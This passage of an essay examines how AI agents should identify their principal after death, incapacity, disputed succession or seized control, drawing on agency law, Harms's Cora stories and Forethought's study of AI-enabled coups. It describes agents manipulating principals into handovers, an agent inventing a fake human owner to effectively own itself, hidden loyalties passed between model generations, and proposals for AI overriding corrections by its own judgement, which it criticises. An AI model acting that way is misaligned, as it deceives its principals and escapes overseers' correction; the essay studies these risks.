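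Under older law, a principal's death could end an agent's authority even if the people dealing with the agent did not know of it. In *Revocation Of Broker's Authority Part 7*, Gross quotes an older court's holding that "there can be no agent where there is no principal." In *Weber v. Bridgman*, a New York case of 1889, Weber had given Hartwig a power of attorney, a document authorising him to act on Weber's behalf. Hartwig did business with Bridgman after Weber died, and the court held the act void even though Bridgman had not heard of the death. The previous Restatement still ended an agent's authority at death without notice, with some exceptions, as *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* explains. Statutes have since softened the rule. For example, California's *Probate Code section 4304*, as published by Public.Law, protects anyone who acts in good faith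 under a power of attorney without actual knowledge of the death, and makes their acts binding on the heirs.

The older rule made people like Bridgman bear the loss from whatever happened between the death and its discovery, while the newer one puts it on the estate. The choice between them matters more when the agent is software, which can make thousands of payments within a few hours.

A principal's death doesn't undo what an agent has already completed. In *In Re Capuzzi Estate*, the Michigan Supreme Court held that a third party must still follow a directive if the agent had done everything necessary before the principal died. Cora would go a little further and finish an order that was still incomplete when she learned of the death.

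Harms is stricter than the law when somebody disappears. An older version of California's Civil Code, which Justia reproduces, covered certain missing people whose deaths a government department would determine. It treated their agents as unaware of the death until officially notified, so the agents could keep acting for them. This makes sense for a human agent, who must answer to a court and whose absent principal may have a family with rent to pay. Harms is more worried about what an AI might do with nobody to correct it.

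If a principal loses mental capacity, the agent's authority to do things she can no longer do herself ends. Under the American Law Institute's rule, this takes effect when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has declared it. But she can sign a durable power of attorney in advance, which preserves the authority or creates it only when she becomes incapable. In Ohio, according to Trellis' *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority*, an agent's authority doesn't lapse with time unless the document provides for that. Even a durable power ends at death. Alper Law's *What Happens to a Power of Attorney After Death?* explains that in Florida no wording can prevent this, and that the executor takes over the dead person's assets.

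When a principal dies, the heirs don't automatically become the new principal. *By Death Of Principal*, an old textbook chapter from Chest of Books, treats agency as a personal relation, so heirs cannot insist that the agent keep working for them. Ana's executor might well inherit the computer her agent runs on, which would give him control of the agent but wouldn't settle whom the agent should serve.

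The effect of Ana's death depends on whom the agent was acting for. If it pays the staff on behalf of the company, her death doesn't end that arrangement, because the company still exists and can appoint somebody else to give the orders. Paying the nurse is different, because the agent did that on behalf of Ana personally. If the fixed person is a company, the problem of death doesn't arise until the company dissolves, but somebody still has to decide who speaks for it.

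Software fits these rules imperfectly, because the Restatement defines an agent as a person who agrees to act for another. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) recommends agency law as a guide, but warns against treating AI systems as equivalent to human agents. Kolt (2026) uses the same law to identify problems of information, discretion and loyalty in AI agents, and argues that the conventional solutions have limits. One limit here is that the threat of a lawsuit may have no effect on a program. A human agent who knows that Ana is dead and keeps spending her money risks being sued, but a program's designers have to build the rule in or give the bank a way to cut the program off.

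### The succession rule

Some notation makes the succession rule more exact. Let P(t) be the principal at time t, and R(t) the procedure for replacing the principal that is in force at that time. At activation, P is Ana and R is whatever procedure she has set, if any. After that:

- P changes to a new person, x, only if the present principal hands over to x, or if events meet the conditions in R(t) and R(t) names x.
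- R changes only if the present principal changes it, or if R itself provides for the change.
- Otherwise, both stay as they are.

Every later principal must therefore trace their position back to Ana through an unbroken series of valid handovers. If Ben stole the role, he is not the principal, no matter how long he has held it, and neither is anyone he appoints.

As before, the agent must judge its own part in any handover by the wishes of whoever is principal beforehand.

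If Ana dies without setting a procedure, the rule provides no successor. P still refers to her, and the agent must again follow old orders, guess or stop. A designer should therefore require a succession procedure at activation, with a default as its last step, such as "if nobody qualifies within 60 days, warn everyone who depends on you and shut down".

P can also be a group. In another of Harms's stories, Prince introduces Cora to his friend Harry and tells her to treat Harry as a principal too. She warns that this seems a very bad idea by her own values, because it will make her less able to empower Prince. He asks whether it is a bad idea by *his* values, and she answers that she doesn't know enough about Harry to say. She confirms that Prince is certain, then obeys.

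Under the succession rule, this is a valid handover from Prince alone to Prince and Harry together. The American Law Institute likewise allows several "coprincipals" to appoint one agent. A second principal is useful because if Prince dies, Cora still has Harry to correct her. But Prince may not realise how much control he is giving up. Cora won't stop listening to either man without his agreement, which protects Prince when Harry later tries to have him removed, but also means that Prince can't dismiss Harry alone. When the two disagree, Cora chooses the option less likely to have unexpected consequences, which will usually favour whichever principal wants less done. So when Harry orders her to mass-produce a new drug and Prince forbids it, she refuses Harry.

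### Cases that strain the rule

Suppose first that Ana is alive but has lost her password and writes from a new address. Under the succession rule she is still the principal, since nobody has handed anything over, but the agent can't tell that it is her. She needs a way back in that doesn't depend on the password, such as two colleagues who can vouch for her. Those colleagues could also let Ben in by vouching that he is Ana, so the agent should send a warning to her old address and wait a few days before it accepts the new one. It should also record the change as a new login for the same principal, so that nobody can use account recovery to appoint a successor.

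If Ana is in a coma, she needs a deputy rather than a permanent replacement, because she may wake up. The American Law Institute requires an agent to follow lawful instructions from the principal and from "persons designated by the principal". If Ana had given Ben a durable power of attorney, he could direct the agent on her behalf while she remained the principal, and she could dismiss him if she recovered. The agent would still judge his orders by her wishes, so he could have it pay the nurse but not himself.

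A disputed will is harder. Suppose Ana's procedure is "whoever my will names", and after her death Ben produces one will and her sister produces another. Nobody knows who the successor is until a court decides which will is valid. The agent shouldn't decide, because it might prefer the claimant who is easier to serve, and it shouldn't serve whoever turns up first. Ana could have prevented most of the harm by also naming a caretaker to keep routine payments going until the dispute is over, without the power to move the reserve or change the procedure.

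Suppose Ana properly hands over to Ben, under a procedure that lets the company's board remove him, and Ben then deletes the clause about the board. The rule as stated allows this, because the present principal may change the procedure. Ana could have written that no successor may touch the clause, but then her old orders would bind the company long after she had gone, like the wills that Hu and Long describe. If the board later proved corrupt, nobody could remove it. A reasonable compromise is to let a successor change the procedure only with the consent of someone who doesn't answer to him, or after a delay in which the board can still act.

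The worst case for the rule is a handover that the agent encouraged. Suppose the agent tells Ana for months that she looks tired and that Ben is very capable. She is of sound mind when she signs the role over to him, so the handover meets every formal condition.

Under the American Law Institute's rules on agency, a principal's consent excuses otherwise disloyal conduct only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed every material fact that it knew or should have known would affect the principal's judgement. By that test, Ana's agent would have had to tell her that it expected Ben to be easier to satisfy. If it didn't, her consent wouldn't count, and she would still be the principal.

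Disclosure protects Ana less if the agent is persuasive enough to tell her everything and still get its way. A designer could forbid the agent to raise the subject of a handover and require confirmation from someone it doesn't advise, but then it couldn't tell Ana she was overworked when she was. Advice against a handover also deserves some suspicion, since an agent could use it to keep a principal it already finds easy to deal with. Cora's warning about Harry seems acceptable because she admits that the objection rests on her own values and leaves the decision to Prince.

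### Agents with nobody left to serve

An ordinary agent will often stop by accident after its user dies, when her bank card expires and the company that runs the model cuts off her account. Until then, an OpenClaw agent on her office computer could keep checking its task list every thirty minutes.

Some agents can keep running without their owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers agents that run on a blockchain, hold their own money and pay for their own computing. Such an agent can go bankrupt, but anyone can revive it decades later by topping up its account. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, already runs agents that hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to fund themselves and create successors. If the owner of such an agent dies, nobody may be able to stop it unless someone built in a way to do so beforehand.

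Hu and Fangting respond with an imaginary technical standard, dated 2035, under which every such agent must have a human owner and a designated heir. Once the owner's death is established, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't, a community of verified humans votes on a new owner, and if too few people vote, the agent passes into common ownership, so there is always a successor. The imaginary standard extends a real draft standard, ERC-7878, which lets the owner of digital tokens record a will and name executors, who pass the tokens on after an announcement of the death and a waiting period. Unlike tokens, an agent continues trading during the wait.

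Hu and Fangting then attack their own design, with language models helping to play both the attackers and the designers. In one attack, a thief bribes witnesses to certify that a living owner has died, and the protocol hands over her agents. In another, someone hides a real death and keeps collecting the agents' earnings. Because the agents change hands automatically, anyone who stands to receive them also has a reason to kill the owner. The fictional designers respond by requiring more witnesses and a delay during which the owner can show that she is alive.

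In Hu and Long's protocol, any authenticated sign of life defeats a claim of death. They argue that death is harder to prove than life, because a living person can provide a signature, while proof of death depends on other people's testimony. Erring towards life is sensible, but the protocol assumes that only the owner controls their key. If Ben has stolen Ana's key, he can use it to defeat true claims of her death for years.

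In the last attack, the agent hires people to pass identity checks for a human it has invented. It names this fake person as its owner's successor, so when the real owner dies, the agent effectively owns itself. The registry still shows a verified human owner with all the right paperwork. The fake owner resembles Armstrong's robot operator, but also has a legal claim to the role on paper. Stricter identity checks would make this attack harder but wouldn't rule it out.

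These attacks are invented, so they don't show how often real ones would happen. Ana can guard against several of them by choosing her successor while she is alive, picking someone her colleagues have met, and keeping the record where the agent can't edit it.

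## Seized control and disputed authority

Someone who seizes control of an AI has real power over it but may have no right to it, unlike the fake owner that an agent invents for itself, who has the right paperwork but no power. Stricter identity checks help against a stolen account, but they make no difference here because everybody already knows who is giving the orders.

### Control, title and legitimacy

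Control is the practical power to direct an AI, retrain it or switch it off. Legal title is the right to direct it under the law or an organisation's own rules. Moral legitimacy concerns whether someone ought to have this power, and is harder to define because people disagree about where it comes from. Usually the same person has all three, so nobody has to ask which the AI should follow, but a person can have one without the others.

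| Case | Who has control | Who has legal title | Who has moral legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights | The thief over the copy, the developer over the original | The developer | Not the thief; the developer's depends on how it uses the model |
| A board removes Ana as chief executive, but she still has the passwords | Ana | Ben, her successor | Ben, unless the board removed her for exposing a fraud |
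| A general overthrows an elected president | The general | The president, until courts accept the new regime | Usually the president |
| An opposition leader wins a lawful election | The old president until the handover, then the winner | The same | Usually the winner, who can still abuse the office |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. After the theft, "whoever controls the model" describes both the developer and the thief. Under the current-occupant rule, each copy serves whoever is running it, so the stolen copy works for the thief. A copy loyal to the developer would refuse, but the thief could retrain it until it complied. The developer could use its legal title in court, but the title would not stop the thief from running or retraining the copy.

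When the board removes Ana on a Friday evening, she may keep control through the weekend even though she has lost her title. An agent that obeys whoever holds the title should stop obeying her once it learns of the vote. But suppose the directors removed her because she had noticed money missing from the pension fund. Ben now holds the title, so the agent will work for people who are hiding a theft.

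A general who takes power in a coup can later gain legal title to it. If he stays in power, he can rewrite the constitution and appoint the judges, and in time courts at home and governments abroad may treat his decrees as law. So it isn't enough to tell an AI to serve whoever has legal title. If that means title under the law now in force, the general can acquire it by signing a decree. If it means title under the constitution as it stood at activation, the AI will ignore every later amendment, including the lawful ones. Ana's changing wishes raise the same dilemma, but here a country's laws change instead of a person's attitudes.

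### Loyalty to a deposed leader

Suppose an AI runs the air defences of a country's capital and serves only Ana, the current president. If Ben, a general, arrests her and takes office, the AI will refuse his orders, and most people would be glad. But it will also refuse them if Ben beats her in a fair election and takes office on the usual day, because its only test is whether he is Ana.

The problem is worse if Ana won't accept that she lost, because she can order the AI to keep Ben out of the capital and it will obey. An AI installed to protect against coups would then be carrying one out for her.

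Under the current-occupant rule, the AI makes the opposite mistake and serves Ben in both histories once he is in charge. A succession rule can distinguish the two histories, but only if the AI, or somebody it relies on, can tell a fair count from a forged one, since a general who has taken the capital can also publish false election results.

### Five votes and one agent

Sometimes the principal is a group. Suppose five directors jointly direct the company's agent and must decide whether to leave the reserve where it is or move it. They vote in turn. The first four vote to leave it, and the fifth votes to move it.

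If the agent treats the board as it would treat one person, it follows the latest instruction and moves the reserve, although four of the five directors voted against that. If the one director in favor had voted first instead of last, the agent would have left the reserve alone. Under majority rule, the reserve stays where it is in both cases. When the instructions come from a single person, though, the latest one should usually win, as with Ana's apples and oranges.

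An agent can handle both a group's votes and a single person's orders by sorting them into rounds. The votes that members cast on one decision form a round, in which the majority wins regardless of the order of the votes. Each order from a single person is a round with one vote. A later round overrides an earlier one.

Somebody then has to define what counts as a round of voting. Otherwise, the director who voted for B could open a new round while the others are absent and win it with his own vote. Companies have rules about notice and quorum (the minimum number of people who must be present) to prevent this, and an agent that serves a board needs them too.

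Membership needs even more protection. If a majority can expel members, three of the five directors can expel the other two, and then two of those three can expel the third. Two people would then direct an agent that used to answer to five, and every vote would have followed the rules. Requiring everyone's consent to expel a director prevents this, but it also lets a director who is stealing from the company veto his own removal.

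### Harry's takeover

Cora, the imaginary agent in Harms's stories, requires the consent of everyone she serves before dropping any of them. She serves Prince and his friend Harry. One night, after Prince has gone to bed, Harry tells her to drop Prince and serve only him. She reasons that Prince would consider this a mistake, and that after the change she would no longer want him to be able to correct it. Even when Harry insists, she refuses to stop listening to Prince unless Prince agrees and understands the consequences.

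Harry then orders Cora to shut down so that he can change her mind himself. She shouts to wake Prince and warn him that Harry is attempting a coup, and she asks Harry whether he is sure he wants to do this without Prince. He tells her to shut up and do it. She shuts down and leaves the two men to settle the matter.

Cora refuses to drop Prince but obeys Harry's order to shut down, which seems odd because the shutdown may have the same result. If a shutdown needed both men's consent, however, either of them could keep a faulty Cora running. Cora also regards obeying such orders as a vital part of Harry's power to correct her. Even so, if Prince sleeps through the shutdown, he may wake up to an agent that serves only Harry.

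A designer could reduce that drawback by requiring one key to stop the system and two keys to modify it. Acting alone, Harry could then switch Cora off but not modify her. This safeguard would have to be outside Cora, since she can't enforce it while she is off.

### Who speaks for an institution

If the principal is a company or a state, it can stay the same while the people who speak for it change. Lawyers and bankers faced this problem long before AI agents did.

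*Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub*, a 1985 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned a failed brokerage, Chicago Discount Commodity Brokers. The commission's lawyer told the Court at oral argument that the firm's president, Frank McGhee, had embezzled several million dollars of customers' money. The commission sued the firm, and McGhee, its sole director and officer, agreed to a court order that put a receiver in charge. The receiver later became the firm's trustee in bankruptcy.

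The regulator wanted to question Weintraub, the firm's former lawyer, about conversations from before the bankruptcy. Attorney-client privilege keeps such conversations confidential unless the client waives the privilege. The client was the firm, so the question was who could waive it on the firm's behalf.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that the trustee could waive the company's attorney-client privilege. In a solvent company, the managers control the privilege. New managers take over that control and may waive the privilege even for what former officers told the lawyer. If the privilege had stayed with McGhee personally, he could have used it to obstruct an inquiry into his own conduct.

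But "control" in this ruling requires more than possession. The trustee took over through a legal process that McGhee himself had agreed to, so the case supports a succession rule in which the company remains the principal while the people entitled to speak for it change. By analogy, an executive who confides in her company's agent should expect her successors to be able to read the conversation.

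Two boards of Venezuela's central bank each claimed the sole right to instruct the Bank of England about gold reserves worth about US$1.95 billion at the time. President Nicolás Maduro had appointed one board and Juan Guaidó the other. Maduro claimed to have won the election of May 2018, which the British government considered deeply flawed. In January 2019 Venezuela's National Assembly announced that Guaidó was interim president, and Britain recognised him in February, although Maduro still ran the country.

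British courts accept their government's statement about who is a foreign head of state as conclusive, a rule lawyers call the one voice principle. The UK Supreme Court therefore decided *“Maduro Board” of the Central Bank of Venezuela v “Guaidó Board”* (2021) without determining who had really won. A lower court had thought Britain might have recognised Guaidó as the rightful president while implicitly accepting that Maduro in fact exercised the powers of the office. The Supreme Court rejected this view and called the distinction outdated. It held that Guaidó was to be treated as president, and Maduro was not for any purpose.

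British courts therefore would not question Guaidó's appointments, but a lower court still had to decide whether to recognise rulings by Venezuela's highest court that the law behind the appointments was void. In 2023 the Court of Appeal refused to recognise the rulings because they depended on treating Maduro as president (Deka Chambers, *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised*, 2023).

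The courts could decide who represented Venezuela's central bank without judging the country's election, because another institution had final authority over who counted as president. An AI's designers could copy this by naming a court or registry whose answer the AI must accept. But that court or registry would then choose the AI's principal. In the Venezuelan case, a foreign government decided who counted as president, and Maduro's side had no say in the decision.

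The gold stayed in London. *Venezuela seeks return of 31 tonnes of gold worth €4bn* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Venezuela's government and opposition agreed in August 2026 to seek its return together, to pay for rebuilding after earthquakes in June. In October, President Delcy Rodríguez ordered officials to begin the procedures (De La Cruz, 2026, *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves*). By then the gold was worth roughly US$4 billion, about twice its value in a British court's 2022 figures (Martinez, 2026, *Venezuela Gold Doubles in Value in London*). The long freeze kept the gold safe from whichever side lacked the right to it, but it also prevented Venezuelans from spending it when they needed it.

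### Coups without soldiers

A court can settle who speaks for a bank because other people will carry out its decision. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to take over a state, considers what happens if AI systems replace those people. Even dictators rely on soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order or warn others about it. If AI systems that obey one person did their work instead, that person would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

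Forethought's April 2025 study concerns AI far more capable than the systems that existed then. Some of the routes it describes also require governments and armies to have deployed such AI widely.

An AI may be openly loyal to one person. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to demand that military AI obey him. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so the robots carry out some of his illegal orders. The robots have correctly identified him as the lawful head of state, but they lack a limit on what his office entitles him to order.

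An AI can also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to benefit. If AI systems that obey only him have replaced his engineers, he can have them build a new generation with a hidden loyalty to him. Each generation can then build the same loyalty into the next, until one is installed in the army's robots. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their goals, though doing this to a prominent system without anyone noticing would have been very difficult in 2025.

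A government could satisfy every rule for identifying a principal without being the AI's real principal. It might log in properly, follow the handover procedure exactly and have its routine orders obeyed for years, while the real principal had never appeared in the AI's records.

Forethought recommends audits that look for hidden loyalties in the model, its training data and the code that produced it. It also wants armies to buy AI from several independent suppliers and divide command so that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. The amount one person may direct would have to be small, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

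### A customer and its supplier

Forethought also recommends that developers restrict what governments may do with their AI, both in the rules they train models to follow and in their contracts. A government can't change a supplier's terms on its own, so such restrictions might stay in place even if a leader wanted to remove them. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) showed how a government may respond.

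Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

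In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

The law at issue in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) defines supply-chain risk broadly, as the risk that someone will sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation already under way abroad. This left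 the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government had also argued that Anthropic might "pull the plug at any time" because of its views.

A supplier can influence a model through training and through its power to change or withdraw the model. Training builds in the supplier's past wishes, such as the root rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, and a customer can test for these before relying on the model. The power to change or withdraw the model lasts as long as the supplier runs it, and its use may depend on managers' future views. A customer that runs a fixed copy on its own machines is no longer subject to that power, but the supplier's training still affects how the model behaves.

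The department's worry is reasonable, since an army can't plan an operation around a tool that may refuse halfway through, and nobody elected Anthropic's managers. But Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, which makes them very different from a secret loyalty. And "all lawful purposes" is a weak limit if the people giving the orders also decide what is lawful. The trade association CCIA criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that it widens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand.

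The appeals court decided whether the department could exclude Claude, not whom Claude should obey. Still, the case shows a gap in Forethought's remedy, because a government that can't rewrite a supplier's terms can drop the supplier and look for one with fewer conditions. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown.

### Obey, stop or judge

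An AI whose operator may be a usurper could obey whoever is in control, stop until someone resolves the dispute, or decide for itself who is legitimate and serve that person.

Let p be the probability that the person in control is a usurper. Suppose serving the wrong side does 100 units of harm, whichever side that is, serving the right side does none, and stopping does 5. If the AI judges for itself, let e be the probability that it picks the wrong side, and assume for simplicity that e is the same whether or not the person in control is a usurper.

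| Policy | Expected cost | Who can exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Obey whoever is in control | 100p | Anyone who can seize control |
| Stop when authority is disputed | 5 | Anyone who can raise a dispute |
| Judge who is legitimate | 100(1 − p)e + 100pe = 100e | Anyone who can mislead the AI |

Obeying has the lowest expected loss when the chance that the operator lacks legitimate authority (p) is below both 5% and the AI's own error rate (e). This is true of most offices most of the time. If there is serious doubt about the operator's authority, the AI should stop unless its own judgement is wrong less than 5% of the time.

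Another advantage of obedience is that it keeps the AI out of politics. If Ben takes over the accounts agent unlawfully, Ana can sue him, and a court can make him return the money. But the policy works only if someone can still reverse the result. After a coup by robot soldiers, there may be no one who can, and 100 would then be much too low a figure for the harm of serving the wrong side.

If an AI stops whenever authority over it is disputed, anyone can disable it by raising a dispute. A competitor could repeatedly email Ana's agent to report that the board has removed her. A general planning a coup could have a friend challenge the president's election in court that morning, so that the air defences would shut down. Stopping also favours whichever side can manage without the AI, such as a general with human soldiers, or Harry, who wanted Cora switched off in the first place.

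Designers can make false disputes harder to raise. They could let only certain people raise one, or require a deposit that the person loses if the complaint is baseless. But anyone who can stop the AI has some control over it, so the list of those people needs its own rules for additions and removals. The AI could also stop only the actions that are hard to undo during a dispute, as a caretaker does while a will is contested. The company's agent would keep paying salaries but leave the reserve alone. This works less well for air defences, where shooting and failing to shoot can both be irreversible.

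The error rate e is hard to keep low because a usurper will try to raise it. He can choose the moment, control the news that reaches the AI, and have another AI draft his legal case. Forethought gives the example of a constitutional crisis in which different authorities disagree about what is legal, and admits that it isn't obvious what an AI should do. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistake. If a general sends ten thousand soldiers against parliament, some of them may see through him, but if one copy of a model accepts his argument, the other 9,999 probably will too. This is another reason for armies to use models from several suppliers.

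### Conditional obedience

Some writers on alignment argue that an AI should obey only under certain conditions. They point out that as technology has advanced, rulers have needed fewer people's cooperation to stay in power, and a ruler with capable enough AI would need nobody's. An AI that always obeys would be ideal for such a ruler. The person most willing to do anything to gain control of the AI is also likely to be among the worst people to have that control.

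Under one proposal, an AI would accept a correction only if its original designers would have intended it, had they known enough. The AI would let people fix errors from its training, and it would change as human values developed in ways the designers would have endorsed. But it would refuse a principal who was exploiting it for his own ends, as a good bookkeeper refuses to falsify the accounts. Supporters add that such an AI has less reason to manipulate its principal. An AI that must follow every order can get its way by influencing the orders it receives, but under this proposal the AI would have to reject a correction that served only itself, because the designers would not have intended it.

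The objection to this test is that the AI would apply it itself. If its values are mistaken, it may conclude that well-informed designers would have agreed with it, and so reject the corrections it needs. It would also decide who its principal is, since it could disqualify anyone by finding that they were exploiting it. An AI that wanted to replace Ana with Ben would no longer need to edit the account settings, because it could decide that Ana's orders had stopped counting.

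The test also makes the AI's real principal an idealised version of its designers as they were when they built it. This is a form of time-fixed designation, and it offers no protection against the designers themselves. An executive who builds in a secret loyalty to himself intends the AI to serve him, and learning more facts might not change his mind.

Being able to recognise a dictator doesn't make an AI fit to govern. Some supporters go further and argue that it does, because the AI would have to understand human values and legitimate government well enough to govern directly. On their view, the humans who oversee it are either a rubber stamp or an obstacle. But a private soldier can recognise that he shouldn't fire on parliament without being fit to run the country. Declining a few kinds of order takes much less judgement than choosing a ruler, and it puts much less power in the AI's hands.

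A narrower kind of conditional obedience relies on that difference. The AI would refuse certain acts no matter who ordered them, such as arresting legislators or building a hidden loyalty into another model. Forethought's proposed rules are mostly of this kind. The AI wouldn't have to work out who the rightful president was, because it would refuse both claimants. It would not appoint a new principal or resist being switched off, so people could still correct it if it refused by mistake. A list of forbidden acts would miss some cases, because a leader can dismantle a constitution through steps that are each legal, and an AI that sees only one step may not recognise the pattern.

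A usurper could still switch the AI off and retrain it without the restrictions, as Harry tried to do. That takes time and skilled help, and it may leave evidence. The refusal is useful mainly because it gives other people time to act.
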